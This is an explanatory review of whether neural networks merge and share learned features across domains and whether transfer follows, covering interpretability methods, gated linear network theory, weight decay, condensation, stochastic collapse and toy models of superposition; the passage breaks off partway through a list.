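# Merging and sharing of learned features in neural networks, and whether transfer between domains follows

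## The claim and its parts

A neural network shares a feature when it uses the same learned pattern or computation in more than one task, language or subject. A common claim about why networks generalise is that a network with limited capacity merges similar patterns and reuses the merged mechanism across many domains. On this view, the network then needs fewer parameters, and its representations become more abstract, meaning that they keep what the domains have in common and drop what is particular to each. Training in one domain should therefore improve performance in the others. The claim combines several statements that need different kinds of evidence.

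### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One popular function, the ReLU, outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given input, the outputs of a layer's neurons form a list of numbers, the layer's activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Training runs examples through the network, computes a measure of error called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters.

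Many training runs add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, write the training objective as the loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², where θ is the vector of all the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error shrinks towards zero.

Large language models are mostly transformers, networks that read text in small pieces called tokens and predict the next one. Their attention heads move information between positions in the text. Their MLP blocks are ordinary layers of neurons that process information at a single position. Both read from a running vector called the residual stream and add their output back to it.

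A feature is a property of the input that a network represents; *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives "past tense" and "sentiment" as examples. Researchers usually think of a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Single neurons seldom correspond to single features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes neurons as typically performing many seemingly unrelated functions.

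A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), an encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds h as b + Dz, where b is a constant offset and each column of D is one feature direction. Training minimises ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z). The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. The middle layer of an SAE, which holds z, has many more neurons than the layer it reads (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026), whereas an ordinary autoencoder has a narrow middle layer.

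Minimising that loss does not guarantee that an SAE finds the features the network uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on randomised networks scored about as well in several settings as SAEs trained on real ones, at least on common aggregate measures. A tidy dictionary entry is therefore a candidate feature that researchers still have to test.

A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out one computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a working definition of a circuit as a small subset of the network's parts and the links between them that, run alone, does a task nearly as well as the whole model, or at least keeps much of its accuracy. They acknowledge that under this definition, a circuit depends partly on the method used to find it.

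The standard causal test is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model:

1. A clean run on the original prompt, with all activations stored.
2. A corrupt run on a changed prompt that lacks the information of interest.
3. A patched run, in which the experimenter swaps one component's activation for its value from the other run and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

A component was necessary under those conditions if putting its corrupt value into the clean run ruins the answer, and it was sufficient if putting its clean value into the corrupt run restores the answer. Lindsey and colleagues ran a closely related test on features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin when given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

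Successful patching does not always identify the mechanism a model normally uses, because the edit can change the answer by activating a pathway that was dormant in the unedited run. Lamsiyah and colleagues work through such a case.

### Four propositions

The interpretability company Goodfire made a short version of the claim in May 2026. Its researchers had found that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, uses the same addition mechanism for plain sums and for questions about months and weekdays. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* attributes this to the finite number of parameters available during training, which creates pressure to reuse them across distinct but related tasks. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it, because they examined a model that had already been trained. They show that the mechanism is shared but not why it developed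 that way.

The reasoning comes from the case for feature re-use in *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), part of which is a counting argument. A method that sorts inputs into N clusters can distinguish N kinds of input, using a number of parameters proportional to N. A representation made of N on-or-off features also has a parameter count proportional to N, but it can distinguish up to 2^N kinds of input, so ten features can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds, compared with ten for ten clusters. The gain arises because each parameter helps to handle many inputs that are not near neighbours of one another. Depth adds to the gain, since the number of paths through a network, and so the number of ways to reuse a part, can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Learning theory suggests that a function with fewer parameters also needs fewer training examples.

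Bengio and colleagues linked feature reuse to abstraction and transfer. They expected abstraction to increase in higher layers, and they expected transfer because different tasks depend on overlapping sets of underlying factors. They cited two transfer-learning competitions in 2011, both won by representation-learning methods. So all parts of the claim had been stated by 2012. But the counting argument only covers what a network can represent and doesn't guarantee that training will find the economical arrangement. The competitions showed that learned representations carried over to new tasks, but not that reuse inside the network was the cause.

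Taken apart, the claim consists of four propositions:

1. Training pushes networks to merge similar patterns.
2. Trained networks do share structure across domains.
3. Sharing saves capacity.
4. Transfer between domains follows from sharing.

Each part of the claim can hold while others fail. A network can share a mechanism without merging any, if it builds a single one early on and later tasks use it. Sharing need not depend on similarity either. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) studies networks in which weight decay promotes neurons that contribute to every task, and its results do not require the tasks to be alike. A network can also merge two mechanisms and save nothing, if connecting each domain to the merged mechanism takes as many resources as a separate copy would.

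The step from sharing to transfer is the one people most often take for granted. Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Suppose a model uses one addition mechanism to answer questions about both months and weekdays, and someone trains it further on months. If the training improves the addition itself, weekday answers should get better too. If it only improves the step that turns August into 8, weekday answers won't improve. The training might also change the addition in a way that helps with months but harms weekday answers, which would be negative transfer through a fully shared mechanism.

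Similarly, a more abstract representation does not necessarily transfer better. One that drops everything particular to its original domains could be worse for a task that depends on those details. A feature that ignores some variation in the input discards information, and Bengio and colleagues recognized that it is hard to know in advance which information a later task will need. They therefore advised separating the underlying factors while discarding as little information as is practical.

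### The opposing picture: a table of shallow circuits

On a rival view, a language model is closer to a very large table of shallow circuits. Each circuit is a short computation suited to a narrow range of inputs, some quick selection determines which circuits contribute, and an apparently general skill is the sum of many special cases. This view is motivated partly by the transformer's architecture, whose fixed number of layers limits how many steps a single pass can perform in sequence but allows many short computations to run in parallel.

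Early evidence came from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models as solving sums with a "bag of heuristics". It sorts individual neurons by simple rules, such as whether the result falls within a certain range or fits a certain digit pattern, and none of these neurons performs addition on its own.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to leave what should be one concept in several disconnected and redundant pieces, and to entangle pieces that should be independent. It compares the result to spaghetti code, with the same logic pasted into many files. Its main example is two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The second had the same architecture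 but started from random weights and was trained by gradient descent to copy the picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and changing single weights mostly alters the skull in orderly ways, for instance in the height of its mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, and changing single weights distorts the image.

That is good evidence that identical behaviour can rest on very different internals. The case for language models is weaker because it relies largely on analogy and behaviour. In three trials of each question, GPT-3 always correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9, but always gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues concede that this does not show whether GPT-4 had unified its counting or merely covered more cases, and they leave open that enough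 data might bring about unification. A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), proposes an extra loss term to encourage regular representations, which makes sense only if ordinary training does not reliably produce them.

They also suggest why duplicates might form. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus needs some arithmetic, but the model's general arithmetic is not yet good enough to build on, so training may produce a separate set of arithmetic rules for calculus. Improving one set would then not improve the other. This is conjecture, but it shows how the order of learning could produce duplicates even where a single mechanism would be more efficient.

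*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) presents a behavioural version of the view, in which a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people. Its example compares chess with "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules. Unless "sufficiently similar" is measured independently of the model's success, almost any result can be made to fit the theory. Even if the theory were confirmed, the model could still share many features internally.

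The two pictures are more compatible than their slogans suggest. A circuit can be both shallow and shared. Goodfire, for example, places Llama's addition mechanism in a single layer. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that leads more directly to the answer. How much of a model's skill depends on each kind of mechanism, and in which domains, is an empirical question.

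### Merging, sharing, clustering and superposition

Merging, or deduplication, replaces several copies of the same learned pattern with one that serves all their uses. For example, a network early in training might have one detector for negation in film reviews and another for negation in medical notes. If a single detector later handles negation in both and the original two are gone, the network has merged them.

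Sharing means that a network uses one feature or circuit in several domains, however that came about. Llama's addition mechanism is an example, though it is unknown whether it began as several mechanisms. A researcher can demonstrate sharing from the finished network alone, but needs to see the network at more than one point in training to demonstrate merging.

In clustering, related features lie close together but remain separate. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a forum post about Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet, reports that the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge lies near features for other things in San Francisco and California. The network still has to represent each of these features, so closeness alone saves no capacity.

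Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions have to overlap. Features can share a space this way without having any meaning in common. For example, three unrelated features can be represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart. When one is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two are active together, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. This distortion is called interference, and it is tolerable as long as the features are seldom active together.

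Superposition matters to the claim because it is an alternative to merging. A network with limited capacity can combine related patterns, or it can pack unrelated ones more tightly. Limited capacity alone does not determine which it does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the drawbacks of tighter packing as interference and neurons with several meanings. If these drawbacks are small enough, a model could keep many separate circuits.

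An SAE can split one concept over several dictionary entries, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, so a tight group of entries may represent several neighbouring features or only one. Whether separately trained networks learn similar features is a different question. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) approaches it by fitting one dictionary to four language models. A positive answer would not show whether any one of those models reuses a feature across domains.

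### When merging saves parameters

The proposition that sharing saves capacity sounds like bookkeeping, and up to a point it is. Suppose that K domains each need a certain mechanism and that a private copy costs c parameters. Separate copies then cost Kc. A shared mechanism costs c only once, but every domain needs an adapter, a set of parameters that converts the domain's own representations into the form the mechanism accepts and converts the result back. For months, August has to become 8 before the addition, and 14 has to become February after it. If each adapter costs a parameters, the shared arrangement costs c + Ka, and merging pays only if

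(K − 1)c > Ka.

With three domains and a mechanism of 1,000 parameters, adapters of 100 bring the total to 1,300, against 3,000 for separate copies. With adapters of 700 the total is 3,100, and merging loses. The number of domains matters too:

| Domains (K) | Separate copies | Shared, adapters of 100 | Shared, adapters of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,300 | 3,100 |
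| 4 | 4,000 | 1,400 | 3,800 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Merging a mechanism across K domains saves capacity only if each adapter uses less than (K − 1)/K of the capacity the mechanism uses. That limit is half for two domains and two-thirds for three, and it approaches the mechanism's full capacity as the number of domains grows. Merging therefore looks best for a large mechanism that many domains can use through small adapters, and worst for a small mechanism that only two domains share.

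The inequality also lets us define two patterns as similar to the extent that a small adapter can connect both to one mechanism. Weekdays and two-digit sums may be similar in this sense even though they look nothing alike to a human reader, and patterns that do look alike may not be. Values of a are hard to find. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind Goodfire's post, leaves for future work how Llama maps a sum back to a month, so a is unknown even in this closely studied case.

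A lower parameter count also doesn't mean that training will find the arrangement with fewer parameters. A network with spare parameters loses nothing by keeping duplicate features unless training penalizes them. Weight decay does, but it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, not the number of weights. One weight of 2 adds 4 to that sum, while two weights of 1 add only 2, so the arrangement with more parameters can have the smaller penalty.

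## Theory: why training can favour shared representations

Weights that serve many tasks get more training than weights that serve only one, so they tend to learn faster. Training can therefore favour sharing even in a network with more parameters than it needs. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) works out this idea for a simplified kind of network.

### Many domains, one hidden route

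A gated deep linear network has no ReLUs. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and switches called gates turn parts of the network on or off for each example. Because the gate settings differ between examples, the network as a whole can solve problems that no purely linear network can.

The main example has M input domains and M output domains, such as M languages for questions and M for answers. Each input domain has its own weights leading into a first hidden layer, and each output domain has its own weights leading out of a second. A single weight matrix connects the two hidden layers. For each data point, gates turn on the weights of one input domain and one output domain and turn off the others, while the middle matrix stays on. This gives M² possible routes through the network, all of which use the same middle matrix.

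Suppose there are M input domains and M output domains, and training pairs each input domain with only K output domains and each output domain with only K input domains. Training then covers KM routes. The weights for any one input or output domain are used in K of those routes, while the hidden weights are used in all KM. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over the routes that pass through it, so the hidden weights receive M times as many contributions and, other things being equal, learn fastest.

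The argument can be made exact. A matrix decomposition splits the task into independent components, and for each component two numbers describe the data: S, the strength of the relation between input and output, and D, the variance of the input. Let B₁ be the strength of the component in the input weights and, by assumption, also in the output weights. Let B₂ be its strength in the hidden weights, and let τ set the time scale. Training then follows two equations:

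τ dB₁/dt = (1/M) B₁B₂ (S − B₁²B₂D)

τ dB₂/dt = B₁² (S − B₁²B₂D)

The product B₁²B₂ is the strength of a complete route. The bracket measures the remaining error, and learning stops when B₁²B₂ reaches S/D.

Multiplying the first equation by 2MB₁ and the second by 2B₂ makes their right-hand sides identical. So MB₁² and B₂² grow at the same rate, and the difference between them never changes. If all the weights start close to zero, that difference stays close to zero too, which gives

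B₂ ≈ √M · B₁.

With seven domains and S/D = 1, for example, B₁ ends at about 0.72 and B₂ at about 1.91. The ratio doesn't depend on K, the number of routes training covers.

### Twenty-one routes solved without training

A simulation with M = 7 and K = 4 used four items, each with a target output of seven numbers that was the same on every route. The network was trained on 28 of the 49 routes and then gave correct outputs on the other 21.

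Suppose training never covered the route from input domain 1 to output domain 6. Other routes have still trained the weights of input domain 1 to turn each item into a certain pattern in the hidden layer, and the weights of output domain 6 to produce outputs from hidden patterns that came from other input domains. If every input domain produces the same hidden pattern for the same item, the new route works the first time the gates connect it. Saxe and colleagues found that the hidden patterns did match across domains. The hidden layer had dropped the information about which domain an item came from, so the representation was abstract as well as shared.

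Transfer clearly follows from sharing in this case because the untrained routes required only a new combination of parts that already worked.

The matching patterns still need an explanation, because nothing in the architecture requires them. The hidden layers had 64 neurons for four items, which left plenty of room for different domains to use different directions. The explanation is a race. Suppose a network contains several possible solutions, in which P routes pass through each hidden pathway. P is 1 if every route has a private pathway and M² if all of them share one. When training covers all the routes, the equations become

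τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₁B₂ (S − B₁²B₂D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² (S − B₁²B₂D).

With ten domains, both factors in front are 1/100 for private pathways, compared with 1/10 and 1 for full sharing. For the same weight values, the shared solution's input and output weights therefore learn ten times as fast, and its hidden weights a hundred times as fast. Once the shared solution has removed the error, the bracket is near zero, so the private pathways have almost no error left to learn from.

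The network shares features here without merging them, because the private copies never grow large enough to need merging. The sharing doesn't come from a need to save parameters either, since the equations include no capacity limit or weight decay. So Goodfire's explanation for the shared addition mechanism in Llama, that the model has a limited number of parameters, is not the only possible one.

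### When the race fails

Training reliably favours the shared solution only if it covers enough combinations of input and output domains. In simulations with ten domains, each input domain had to be trained with about 40% of the output domains. Below that threshold, the shared solution's advantage was too small, and errors on untrained combinations were large.

Large initial weights also prevent the result. Networks with small and large initial weights all learned the trained routes perfectly, but only those with small initial weights solved the untrained ones. A wide network with large random weights already has many random features and can fit the data by adjusting them slightly. Its hidden patterns therefore stay close to their initial values, which differ between domains. The equations are consistent with this. Learning speeds depend on the current size of the weights, so a small lead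 compounds when all weights start near zero, whereas large weights can remove the error before any solution gets ahead.

The theory also relies on strong assumptions. The researchers set the gates by hand, so the network did not have to learn which domains to connect. They assumed that every route has the same mapping from items to outputs, which guarantees that one hidden representation will work for all of them. Real domains may share only part of a mapping.

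Experiments with images relaxed the second assumption. Each input domain showed handwritten digits or small photographs under its own transformation, such as a rotation or a scrambling of the pixels, and each output domain had its own reordering of the labels. With digits, 100 domains on each side gave 10,000 tasks, and accuracy on untrained routes approached accuracy on trained ones once training covered about 40% of the tasks. The photographs gave a similar result with 1,600 tasks, although the images first passed through part of a network already trained on the same collection. The gates were still set by hand in both experiments.

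### Networks that learn their own gates

A ReLU neuron acts as its own gate, passing a signal on when its input is positive and blocking it otherwise, so an ordinary network could in principle learn a gating scheme during training. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) includes an argument that a two-layer network can contain a gated structure, but the argument does not establish whether training would find it.

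*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) examines the pathways that a ReLU network learns in training. The network received an item and one of three contexts, and had to list the item's properties. Some properties were the same in all contexts and others belonged to only one. The trained network had one pathway that was active in all three contexts and three others that were each active in two. No neuron was active in only one context, although a natural design would have given each context its own private pathway. *Make Haste Slowly* identifies the learned scheme as the fastest-learning one available to the network, using a proof that relies on simulations for the last two candidates. The overlap grew with four and five contexts, where the network had a common pathway and one further pathway for each context, each active in all but one context.

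At least in this task, the race still favours sharing when nobody supplies the gates. However, the result is less tidy than the hand-gated one, because each pathway produces some output that is wrong for the current context and the other pathways cancel it. The neurons are shared, but none of them represents what the contexts have in common in a form that another task could reuse directly. Further training on one context could easily disrupt the cancellation in the others. Every item appeared in every context during training, so the experiment had no equivalent of the 21 untrained routes.

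A smaller experiment in the same work shows that the solution a network learns fastest need not be the one with the fewest pathways. A ReLU network had to separate four points into two classes, which it could do with two pathways, each shared by the points in one class, or with four, one for each point. A distance Δ controlled how easy the two-pathway solution was to learn. When Δ was below √(2/3), about 0.82, the four-pathway solution was faster to learn and the network adopted it, although two pathways would still have worked.

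*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves that, in two-layer linear networks, the same function can arise from different hidden representations, and the same representation can support different functions. Two networks can therefore give identical answers on the same task but differ in how much each relies on shared representations, depending on how they were trained.

### How abstract a representation becomes

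The race makes the hidden code either shared or not, but real representations are often partly shared. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measured the degree of sharing with an abstraction score, α. For example, a network might be shown red and blue squares and circles. The difference between its average activations for red squares and red circles defines one direction for shape, and the same difference for the blue shapes defines another. The score α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if the network represents shape in the same way for both colours, and 0 if the directions are perpendicular.

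In their linear model, the final score depends on the data. Let ν be the strength of the part that depends on particular combinations of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. With νₓ for the inputs and νᵧ for the targets, training ends at

α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)).

Suppose νₓ = 1, so that the raw inputs have an abstraction score of zero. If the targets don't depend on combinations, νᵧ is 0 and the network still reaches a score of 1. If νᵧ is 1/4, it only reaches 1/3. A network therefore becomes more abstract when its targets follow the same pattern across domains than when they are specific to each combination. Greater depth raises the score, and the size of the initial weights controls how high it gets during training. In ReLU networks, the score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

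The score α is directly related to one kind of transfer. Someone could train a simple classifier on the network's activations to tell red squares from red circles, then test it on blue ones. Under mild assumptions, its error rate is about Φ(−αr), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r measures how well separated the blue shapes are. With r = 2, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 25% at α = 1/3 and 50%, or chance, at α = 0. This measures transfer of a readout from a fixed network, not how further training on red shapes would affect performance on blue ones.

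### What weight decay rewards

Weight decay gives a second reason to share features and, unlike the first, this one comes from a penalty on the network's weights. Because each ReLU neuron has both incoming and outgoing weights, penalising squared weights does not necessarily favour spreading a computation over many small weights.

A neuron with input weights w and output weights v contributes v · max(0, w·x) to the output, with one entry of v for each task. Doubling w and halving v leaves the contribution unchanged, so training can rescale them to reduce the penalty. The neuron's share of the penalty, leaving out the constant λ, is ½(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²). For a fixed product ‖w‖‖v‖, this is smallest when the two lengths are equal, and it then equals that product. If we describe the same neuron with w rescaled to length 1, this minimum is ‖v‖, the unsquared length of its output weights. Shenouda and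 colleagues base their analysis of multi-task networks on this equivalence.

Now suppose K tasks all need the same neuron, each with an output weight of 1. If each task has its own copy, each copy adds 1 to the penalty, for a total of K. If the tasks share one neuron, its output weights are (1, 1, …, 1), a vector with Euclidean norm √K, so the penalty is √K. Sharing reduces the penalty from 4 to 2 for four tasks, and from 100 to 10 for a hundred.

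Some duplication doesn't increase the penalty, though. Ten exact copies of the shared neuron, each feeding all K tasks at a tenth of the strength, have a penalty of √K/10 each and √K in total, the same as the single neuron. This follows from the triangle inequality for the copies' output vectors, ‖v₁ + v₂‖ ≤ ‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖, where the two sides are equal only if v₁ and v₂ point the same way. Merging two copies reduces the penalty most when they feed different tasks, and not at all when they feed the same tasks in the same proportions. For output vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, merging reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.73.

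In practice, duplicate neurons are rarely identical. Shenouda and colleagues prove that if two neurons have sufficiently similar input weights and feed entirely separate sets of outputs, replacing them with one shared neuron lowers the sum of loss and penalty. The replacement causes a small error, but the reduction in penalty outweighs it. How similar the neurons must be depends on the data and on λ.

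The theorem requires the detectors to be similar, not the tasks. If a network represented negation in different directions for film reviews and medical notes, the theorem would give no reason to merge the two detectors.

In a simulation, the researchers trained networks of 150 ReLU neurons on 50 examples with three outputs, generated by a network of five neurons. With weight decay, five neurons remained active, and all five contributed to every output. With a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, 85 remained active, and with no penalty, 130 did. This result strongly supports the theory in a small case, though a compact shared solution was known to exist and training ran for two million steps.

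In practice, too, weight decay puts almost no pressure on a network to remove parallel copies. In an image classifier trained with weight decay, replacing a layer of 512 neurons with an equivalent layer of 99 barely changed the accuracy or the sum of squared weights, which went from 3,823 to 3,817.

### Condensation

A lower penalty for the merged arrangement doesn't show that training gets there. Research on condensation looks at the path. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, define it as the tendency of neurons in the same layer to gather into groups with similar outputs. In a ReLU network, two neurons whose input weights point in exactly the same direction act as one, because

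a₁ max(0, cw·x) + a₂ max(0, w·x) = (ca₁ + a₂) max(0, w·x)

for any positive c. With other activation functions, such as tanh, the equivalence is only approximate.

Condensation usually requires small initial weights, as does the neural race. Neurons start in random directions, quickly gather into a few groups, and then form more groups as the network fits finer details of the data. The neurons that gather at the start have not learned anything yet, and the number of distinct patterns increases over the rest of training. This order doesn't fit very well with the popular picture of merging, in which a network combines several learned patterns into one.

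Weight decay can produce something closer to the popular picture. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, started a two-layer ReLU network of 200 neurons with large weights, which normally prevent condensation. They describe three stages:

1. The network fits the data quickly, within about 450 passes in their main experiment, while its neurons still point in many directions.
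2. Weight decay shrinks the neurons until their sizes settle, at around 16,000 passes. The directions begin to narrow but remain spread out.
3. The neurons turn towards a few common directions, and by 80,000 passes they form tight groups. Error on new data also falls late in training.

Weight decay prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so a small error remains. How strongly a neuron would correlate with this error depends on the direction it points, and neurons turn towards the directions where the correlation is at an extreme. For n training examples with a single input number, there are at most 4n such directions, so with four examples, 200 neurons would turn towards at most 16 directions. As weight decay shrinks the network's weights, the remaining error grows and the pull towards these directions becomes stronger.

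In this theory, after a network has fitted the data, its many different neurons form a few groups. This is the best theoretical case for the first proposition, that training merges similar patterns. But the theory covers only two-layer networks with one-dimensional inputs, and its theorems assume, among other things, that neurons already point in nearly the same direction. In further experiments, the networks also settled on more directions than the target function required.

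Condensation doesn't remove surplus neurons, so a group of 50 aligned neurons computes what one could but still uses 50 neurons' worth of parameters. Saving parameters requires combining the neurons afterwards, as *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) does for networks that simulate combustion and classify images. Training creates little pressure to combine them. If the gradient of the loss is zero in a narrow network, it remains zero when a neuron is split into two with the same input weights and the original output weight is divided between them.

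The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Xu and colleagues show in their overview that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has clear condensation in its last convolutional layer but much less in its first. They call condensation a tendency that training settings can strengthen or suppress.

They also connect condensation with generalisation in transformers. The training data included fourteen of the sixteen ordered pairs of four simple arithmetic operations. With large initial weights, the transformer only memorised its examples. With smaller ones, it handled new numbers for the trained pairs, and with the smallest, it also solved the two omitted pairs. Condensation became stronger as the initial weights got smaller. In the weight-decay study, a strong penalty likewise aligned a transformer's attention weights and substantially raised accuracy on two omitted pairs. Both results resemble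 the 21 untrained routes, but in each case one setting changed both condensation and generalisation, so they don't show that condensation caused the generalisation.

### Stochastic collapse

Noise in training can also make neurons more alike. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small random batch of examples, so the updates are noisy. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every batch gives them identical updates, so they stay identical. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) argue that the noise attracts neurons towards such states.

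This happens because repeated random multiplication tends to shrink a quantity even when its average over many runs stays constant. If each step multiplies the quantity by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, one step up and one step down leave it at 0.75 of its starting value, so almost every run shrinks towards zero. A small difference between two neurons behaves similarly, because the noise acting on it is roughly proportional to the difference itself.

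Whether the attraction wins depends on the loss. In one dimension, with the identical state at zero, the condition is

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

where L″ is the curvature of the loss and D″ describes how quickly the noise grows with distance. The noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If L″ is negative, the loss would fall if the neurons moved apart, yet enough noise can still hold them together. Collapse can therefore combine neurons that the task would be better served by keeping separate, and finding collapsed neurons is no evidence that their patterns were similar in any useful sense.

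In experiments with two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, training produced large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, but changes in batch size had no such simple effect. Keeping the learning rate high for longer before lowering it also reduced the number of independent neurons and improved accuracy on new images. In a simplified linear model, noise stops the network from learning weak patterns, many of which are accidents of the training data, and this may explain the improvement. The benefit comes from ignoring patterns rather than reusing them in another domain. The mathematical case is also stronger for neurons whose weights shrink to zero than for neurons that become identical. For identical neurons, the evidence is a toy example and these experiments.

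### Close together or truly merged

Nearly identical neurons are still separate neurons. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, prove when the last gap can close. Let d be the distance between the weights of two neurons before an update and d′ the distance after it. Let η be the learning rate and L a bound on how sharply the update changes with the weights, which for gradient descent is the largest curvature of the loss. Then

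(1 − ηL)d ≤ d′ ≤ (1 + ηL)d.

If ηL is 0.5, a single update can at most halve the distance between two neurons. Twenty such updates could reduce it to a millionth of its original size, but never to zero. When the learning rate is below 1/L, different neurons can therefore cluster but not merge. Above 1/L, the lower bound no longer rules out a merger, but it doesn't guarantee one. The upper bound holds at any learning rate, so neurons that become identical stay identical. The result covers common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and the researchers argue that real training often moves into the range where mergers are possible.

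By this standard, the condensation theorems predict clustering. They assume infinitely small updates, under which the angles between neurons shrink exponentially but never reach zero. The experiments on stochastic collapse also demonstrate clustering, since two neurons counted as identical if they differed by up to 10% of their size. Only training above the critical learning rate allows exact and permanent merging. The difference between clustering and merging hardly affects the network's current output, because a tight cluster of ReLU neurons acts almost like a single neuron. It could matter for later training, which can separate clustered neurons and give them different functions but cannot separate merged ones.

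All of these results about merging and clustering also concern neurons in the same layer, where two neurons can swap places without changing what the network computes. Copies of a mechanism in different layers have no such symmetry. If a language model learned one set of arithmetic rules in an early layer and another in a late one, neither condensation nor stochastic collapse would merge them.

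## Toy models: when features are packed, placed together or merged

The common claim concerns networks with too few neurons for their tasks, but the networks in the neural race and weight-decay studies had more than they needed. Researchers can study a shortage directly in a small autoencoder, because they choose how many features the data contain and how many dimensions the network has to represent them.

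### The ReLU autoencoder

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generated inputs x made of n numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so features are sparse when S is high. The network squeezes the n numbers into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

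h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, and b is a list of offsets. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assign to feature i.

With dense features, training gives each of the m most important features its own perpendicular direction and ignores the rest. A network without the ReLU can do no better at any level of sparsity. As the features become sparser, however, the ReLU network starts to represent more features than it has dimensions, beginning with the less important ones. The fraction of a dimension that feature i receives is

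Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that shares its direction with no other has D = 1. Now suppose two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, with W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1. Elhage and colleagues call this an antipodal pair. For the first feature,

D₁ = 1² / (1² + (−1)²) = 1/2,

and the second gets the other half. For three directions 120 degrees apart, the same formula gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3 each. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average came out at one half over a wide range of sparsity, because training had arranged the features in antipodal pairs.

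Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out when it is worthwhile to store a pair of features in one hidden value. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The hidden value is the first feature minus the second. One ReLU reads the first feature from positive values and another reads the second from negative values, so the network makes a mistake only when both features are active and cancel out. The expected error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05. Storing both features gives a lower expected error whenever p is below one half. This depends on the ReLU, since a linear readout recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

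### Correlated features and the price of merging

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on sets of correlated features, which were always active or inactive together but took separate random values. What happened depended on how much room there was:

1. With enough room, the correlated features got perpendicular directions. This held even in networks that packed many features together, because each feature then shared space mainly with features from other sets.
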